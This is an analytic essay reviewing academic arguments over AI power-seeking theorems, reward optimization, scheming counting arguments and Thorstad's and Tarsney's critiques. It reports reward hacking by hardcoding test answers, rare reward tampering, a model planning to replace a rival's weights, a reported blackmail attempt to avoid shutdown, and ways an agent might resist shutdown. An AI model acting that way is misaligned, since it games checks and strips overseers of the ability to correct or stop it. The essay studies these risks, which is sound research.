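
When Turner announced the 2022 paper, he wrote that the earlier one "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the optimization target. He thought the newer paper made this mistake less strongly, because it discusses utility functions and learned policies and because he had edited it after recognising the mistake. He later added disclaimers to the earlier paper, which he said made it "at least passable" in this respect. He also worried that sharing the new results would reinforce a misguided way of thinking about utility maximisation.

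Turner remained proud of the first paper and considered it well written within its scope. He thought the second might apply to realistic agents and training processes, and that its results were informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as the number of diamonds or paperclips their choices lead to. This claim is narrower than one about every network trained with rewards, and it leaves open how often training produces such decision-makers.

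Turner's criticism became harsher in a 2024 memo about arguments for existential risk from AI. He wrote that the idea of reward maximisation had led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving the power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing the two papers as evidence.

The memo's main target was a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training while secretly pursuing other goals. In Carlsmith's version, a schemer can have many different goals and still get high reward, whereas a model that is not scheming needs fairly specific ones. More schemers are therefore possible, so we should expect training to produce one unless there is some other reason not to.

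Turner replied with an example that other critics had used, a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and the network trains on 992 of them. The number of functions that answer those 992 correctly, whatever they do on the rest, has more than 430 million digits. Networks trained on this task generalise, even though almost all of these functions fail on new problems and counting them would lead one to expect the network to fail too.

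The example shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict what training produces. Turner suggested that a better argument would estimate how much of the space of network weights leads to each kind of behaviour, since one function may correspond to far more settings of the weights than another. Evan Hubinger, another AI researcher, said that his own counting arguments had always concerned network weights or a prior favouring short programs. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to make the argument, and that the prior over programs is irrelevant to neural networks. By that standard, Turner's own earlier bound on the probability of power-seeking reward functions also has little relevance to neural networks, because it assumed such a prior.

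Turner did not argue in the memo that trained agents won't seek power. He explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to be autonomous, a large exception now that developers train models to carry out long tasks on their own. He still worried about people building agents and instructing them to complete large-scale projects, and he supported decisive countermeasures if anyone observed autonomous power-seeking.

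In the memo, Turner had also cited the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, as evidence against Bostrom's pessimism about reinforcement learning. One commenter objected that Bostrom was discussing systems that act in the world on their own and receive reward from what happens there, so success with rated outputs is weak evidence about them.

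### Systems that search

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that Turner's view fails for systems that plan. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network estimates how good each position is. As the search goes deeper, it reaches positions where the game is over and replaces the estimates with actual results. Gwern compared the network to a cache of approximate answers that saves the search from repeating work. Programs of this kind would give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, because they were rewarded for winning, whatever the margin.

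Turner replied that the network had learned its estimates from past rewards and that AlphaZero's search relied on those estimates. The whole system might therefore be pursuing something that had correlated with reward in the past, such as winning. He agreed that reward would be the target if the system relied mainly on a search on the reward signal itself. His essay had conceded something similar about AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser.

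Gwern is right that enough search corrects a mistaken estimate, and this matters because planning is what makes advanced agents worrying. But AlphaZero is a poor test of Turner's claim. In chess, winning is both the task and the source of reward, so the program never has to choose between them. Its search also covers only moves on the board, none of which could alter the computer that records the score. An agent that plans in the wider world might have to choose between reward and the task, and its choice would depend on which one its plans aimed at.

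Another participant in the discussion cautioned that policy-gradient training could still produce an agent that plans or optimises, even though it merely strengthens some actions and weakens others. Language models similarly acquire complex abilities from the simple task of predicting the next word. The update rule shows that training need not produce a reward optimiser, but it does not show what training will produce.

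### Reward hacking in language models

Critics later got what looked like direct evidence against Turner from language models. Models trained with reinforcement learning often "reward hack", for example by hardcoding the answers to a program's tests instead of writing the program. Turner says he almost accepted this as a refutation and drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed.

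Turner then decided that the term covers two different behaviours, specification gaming and reward optimization. A model games a specification when it scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding answers. If a reward optimizer must choose between doing the task and getting reward, it reliably chooses reward, and it might overwrite the code that calculates its score. Turner's 2022 essay was about reward optimizers, and he judged that the behaviour people had observed was almost purely specification gaming.

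The distinction matches the essay's original definition of a reward optimizer. It is harder to apply to a particular model, because a model that hardcodes answers may do so out of habit or because it wants the reward. Turner acknowledged that researchers do not know how to test reliably for the difference. A model may write that it wants a high reward when it means only that it wants to do well, or because its training data describes AIs as talking this way. It may also want reward as a means to something else.

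As direct evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged versions of its model Claude towards modifying their own reward function. He reports 8 modifications in 33,000 trials, and the rate was far below 1% however it is counted. This is good evidence that those models did not reliably tamper with their rewards when they could. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because a model could aim for reward without considering tampering, or pursue reward without changing the mechanism that assigns it.

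Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that a network would have no concept of reward early in training, and that other goals would be in place by the time it developed one. But a language model is trained on text about reward and reward-seeking AIs before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could then strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the stereotype of a smart AI that always pursues its reward. He also thinks developers could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose.

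Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward-maximising system, and he has published conditions that would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a trained system choosing to get more reward rather than complete its task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The system must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on demonstrations of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

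To refute a companion prediction about the cause of the behaviour, researchers would have to meet all of those conditions and also give evidence that the behaviour did not come from imitating stories about AI. They could repeat the result with a model trained without any text about AI, show that the behaviour persists after the stereotype of the badly behaved AI is removed from a model, or credibly trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

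These conditions are stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which does not require tampering. A model that reliably chose reward over the task, but never interfered with how people assigned the reward, would fit the definition without contradicting either prediction.

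## Thorstad's critique of the step from keeping options open to disempowering humanity

Thorstad's critique applies even if training produces agents of the kind the theorems describe, which Turner doubts. People also keep their options open, for example by saving money, but hardly any try to rule the world. Anyone arguing that AI will cause catastrophe has to explain why AI agents, unlike most people, would go as far as disempowering humanity.

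### Three claims about instrumental goals

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims that need separate support. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things, such as survival or money, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom treated Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization.

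Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Knowing that money is useful for one goal isn't enough to predict what an agent with several goals will do.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and fewer still want control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

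Thorstad then argues that Carlsmith's argument for existential risk requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents, he argues, will seek power over humans, and their power-seeking will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the steps about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. But Thorstad concludes that the full argument requires the stronger claim, because an agent can seek some power over people and stop far short of disempowering everyone.

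Thorstad is right that the degree matters, but Carlsmith doesn't need a claim as broad as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which concerns a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough.

Rory Svarc had raised the same objection, noting that states seek power without obliterating their rivals. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI may want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, but say their argument only needs instrumental convergence to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They add that states deter each other because their strength is comparable, and that people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They also argue that an AI would have more reason to turn on people if they kept destroying and replacing systems like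 it. These are reasonable grounds for concern, but they rest on assumptions about relative strength and how people treat AI, which are not part of the theorems.

### Five challenges and an earlier model

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to results of this kind. "Premise shifting" means that a theorem supports a claim other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The "wise fool" problem is that the agents in a model are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. "Designer neutrality" means that a model assumes almost nothing about the people who design the agents. A threat lacks "durability" if a simple technical change would remove it. "Amorality" means that the agents in a model have little moral understanding or motivation, so the results may not extend to agents that have more.

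He applied all five to a model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. Their agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and maximises the total value it assigns to those regions. If it is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. If the region's condition can change the total by at most 10 units, the agent will still take resources from it to gain 15 elsewhere.

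Thorstad finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. For agents that do care about humanity, he argues that the model replaces a question about goals with one about trade-offs, which moral philosophers have long discussed. The model contains no reason why designers would assign humanity's region a low weight. They could also limit the agent's utility, or tell it to ignore acts that people would probably judge catastrophic. An agent too simple to follow such limits would be a wise fool, and one that ignored the moral case for them would be amoral. Thorstad calls assigning humanity a high weight "a simple matter" for designers. This is true in the model, where the weight is a number, but developers can't set a trained network's goals so directly.

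The 2026 paper leaves this model out and keeps three challenges to Turner and colleagues: premise shifting, threat durability, and "motivational inertness". The last incorporates much of what Thorstad had said about designers and morality.

### From avoiding shutdown to seeking control

Thorstad reads the theorems as mainly supporting a claim he calls Shutdown Avoidance, which is that an agent whose goals would lead to humanity's disempowerment will probably resist attempts to shut it down. This claim assumes that the agent already has such goals, so it can't show that agents will have them. It belongs later in Carlsmith's argument, as an answer to people who say we could simply switch a dangerous system off.

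This reading is too narrow, because the theorems are not restricted to agents with catastrophic goals. Where their conditions hold, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions, including harmless-looking ones, so an agent rewarded only for fetching coffee could come into conflict with whoever controls its off switch. How far the conflict goes depends on what the agent has to do to stay on. It might hide a copy of itself, persuade its operators or disable one switch, and none of these requires taking over the world. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but the theorems don't address whether it is necessary.

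Turner and colleagues tried to connect keeping options open to disempowering humanity with their conjecture about resources. Thorstad considers two ways to support that conjecture. One is that resources keep more options open and stop people from closing them off. Following Gallow, he replies that getting rid of humans might also remove options. He adds that an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

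The other way is to argue that agents tend to seek POWER, which sounds dangerous in itself. But POWER is an average ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In 2024, Thorstad also compared POWER with three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, take away their ability to build a flourishing life, or take away their influence over how civilisation develops. An agent can gain POWER without doing any of these.

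Turner and colleagues presented the step to resources as a conjecture, so this objection doesn't reveal an error in their paper. It does apply to anyone who cites the theorems as though they included that step. POWER could still be harmful, because one agent's ability to achieve its goals may come at the expense of another's.

Tarsney illustrates this with a group ordering a pizza. If everyone would accept any topping someone else suggested, each person has complete power over the order. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't block it. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power for oneself requires disempowering others, and a proof of the conjecture would have to settle that question.

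### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, to show that the threat is not durable. Each of these states is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem that favoured survival now favours Dreamland.

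In the earlier example, an agent can shut down or settle in A or B, and with γ close to 1, shutdown is optimal in a third of the reward assignments. Suppose nine Dreamland states replace shutdown and the agent can stay in any of them. There are now eleven final states, and if their rewards all differ, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 9/11 of the assignments, or about 82%. The last two rows of the table cover goals that do not distinguish between some of the states.

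| Harmless states | What the goal tells apart | Share of assignments favouring the harmless states |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Shutdown, A and B | 1/3 |
| Nine in Dreamland | All eleven states | 9/11 |
| Nine in Dreamland | Dreamland as a whole, A and B | 1/3 |
| Nine in Dreamland | Only Dreamland and everything else | 1/2 |

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers can easily solve the problem by teaching their agents about Dreamland, and agents that won't shut down will count sheep instead. Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but making it would mean giving up the kind of counting their own conclusion depends on. We could then infer little about whether agents avoid shutdown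 from the fact that it is a single state.

A defender can give the reply and still count states, but count them separately only if the learned goal distinguishes them. This is the same restriction as counting features instead of individual states. An agent that wants paperclips gets none anywhere in Dreamland, so it values all nine states there alike and the share returns to a third. But if the goal doesn't distinguish A from B either, the same rule raises the share to a half.

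The defender therefore has to argue that learned goals distinguish many more outcomes outside Dreamland than inside it. This is plausible for agents that people build to change things in the world, since counting sheep changes nothing outside the machine. But it is a claim about goals, and Thorstad is right that the structure of the environment can't establish it.

His easy solution is less convincing, because Dreamland is permanent only by assumption. A real Dreamland would run on a computer that someone could switch off, and an agent that valued its time there would have a reason to stop them.

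### Relabelled values

Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearranged versions of them. He imagines an agent that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to any other state, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the lower values would give an agent that avoids shutdown, but it would be a different agent. The count is relevant only if slightly different design or training could easily have produced the rearranged values. Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent agent that can learn values and has been trained reasonably well.

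Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Different parents and genes might have made him a different person, but he doesn't think he could easily have had these two values the other way round. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. A crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options. Yet adding these options makes him hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

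Thorstad describes the theorems as being about "most involutions" of an agent's values, which is not quite accurate. An involution only swaps states in pairs, whereas the theorems' definition of "most" counts every permutation, as does Thorstad's own formal statement of it. The results can differ. If shutdown, A and B have rewards 3, 2 and 1, four of the six permutations favour going right, but only two of the four involutions do (the four include the permutation that changes nothing). The objection doesn't depend on this slip, because neither count is the probability that training will produce such values.

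The old lady example shows that the number of bad options is poor evidence about what an agent will do, but not that training will give AI agents good values. We find Thorstad's example convincing because we assume he had a fairly normal upbringing, and the dispute is about whether training works as well as such an upbringing. Krakovna and Kramar, for instance, argue that training leaves an agent's goals in new situations largely undetermined.

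Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because a catastrophe would require severe misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To disempower humanity, an agent would have to care far too little about avoiding that outcome, or value something else enough to outweigh it. He argues that known examples of misplaced goals are far less extreme and often involve very simple systems, such as an agent that put a bucket over its head so that it would see fewer dry tomatoes.

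He also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a scenario that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used to illustrate the danger of badly specified goals. He asked the model to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

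The answer is evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what would motivate a model in the middle of a task. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave leading AI models opportunities to escape oversight, and one model planned to replace a competing model's weights with its own. They also cite a report that Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. This behaviour falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it shows that good answers about hypothetical cases don't guarantee good behaviour. In 2024, Thorstad distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation, and said that anyone who expects AI to lack the motivation must argue for it. These results are some evidence for that expectation, though only at a small scale.

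### Tarsney's partial defence

No published work appears to answer Thorstad's three challenges one by one. Tarsney comes closest. He agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he thinks the idea contains some truth and tries to make that truth precise.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He asks how a "random agent", one with the unknown goals described earlier, would choose between two positions, X and Y. He proves a result for each of four ways in which X might give more power than Y.

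| How X gives more power than Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | Is more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and others besides | Is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries in every direction | Is more likely to choose X than Y |

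"In every direction" means that, from any lottery available at Y, an agent at X could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving an agent this kind of power, because they help with almost any goal. An agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept at least a small risk to gain such power. This supports something like Goal Pursuit, but the acceptable risk could be tiny, so it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

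Survival fits the simplest definition, in the top row, because a living agent can get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has other choices too. The argument assumes that doing nothing and being dead have the same consequences, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation. It doesn't need the exact relabelled copy that random ghosts in Pac-Man rule out.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, and it may then be impossible to rank the options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the last at 0, while one that is hard to please values a single outcome at 1 and the others at 0. The table shows the best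 expected utility each agent can get from each option. The bottom row shows the same for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

| Option | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Absolute power | 1 | 1 |

The agents disagree about which of the first two options is better, and Tarsney assumes nothing about which kind of agent is more common. He uses choices of this form to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will prefer.

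Absolute power avoids this problem because no agent that maximises expected utility can do better than having it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects better predictions for agents within reach of such power than for agents in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more of it has serious drawbacks. Even absolute power is tempting only if the alternatives are worse. In the example, it doubles the hard-to-please agent's expected utility, but the easy-to-please agent gains nothing because it could already rule out the one outcome it dislikes.

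Carlsmith has since come to a similar view. In his 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is harder than that, the AI has to weigh its chance of success, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. He imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check endlessly that the paperclip exists, but it would mean a month away from their family, so they stay at home.

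Carlsmith also discusses someone who wants the money in a bank but has an inhibition against stealing it. He notes that an AI with many easy routes to power might find one that its inhibitions don't rule out, for example by deceiving people in a way that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. Scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank might therefore do little to restrain a very capable agent if they apply only to particular methods. The agent would be more restrained if it also objected to the result, as Thorstad thinks most people object to world domination. We can't use Tarsney's theorems to estimate how often trained agents would have this objection, because he treats aversion to seeking power and attraction to it as equally likely.
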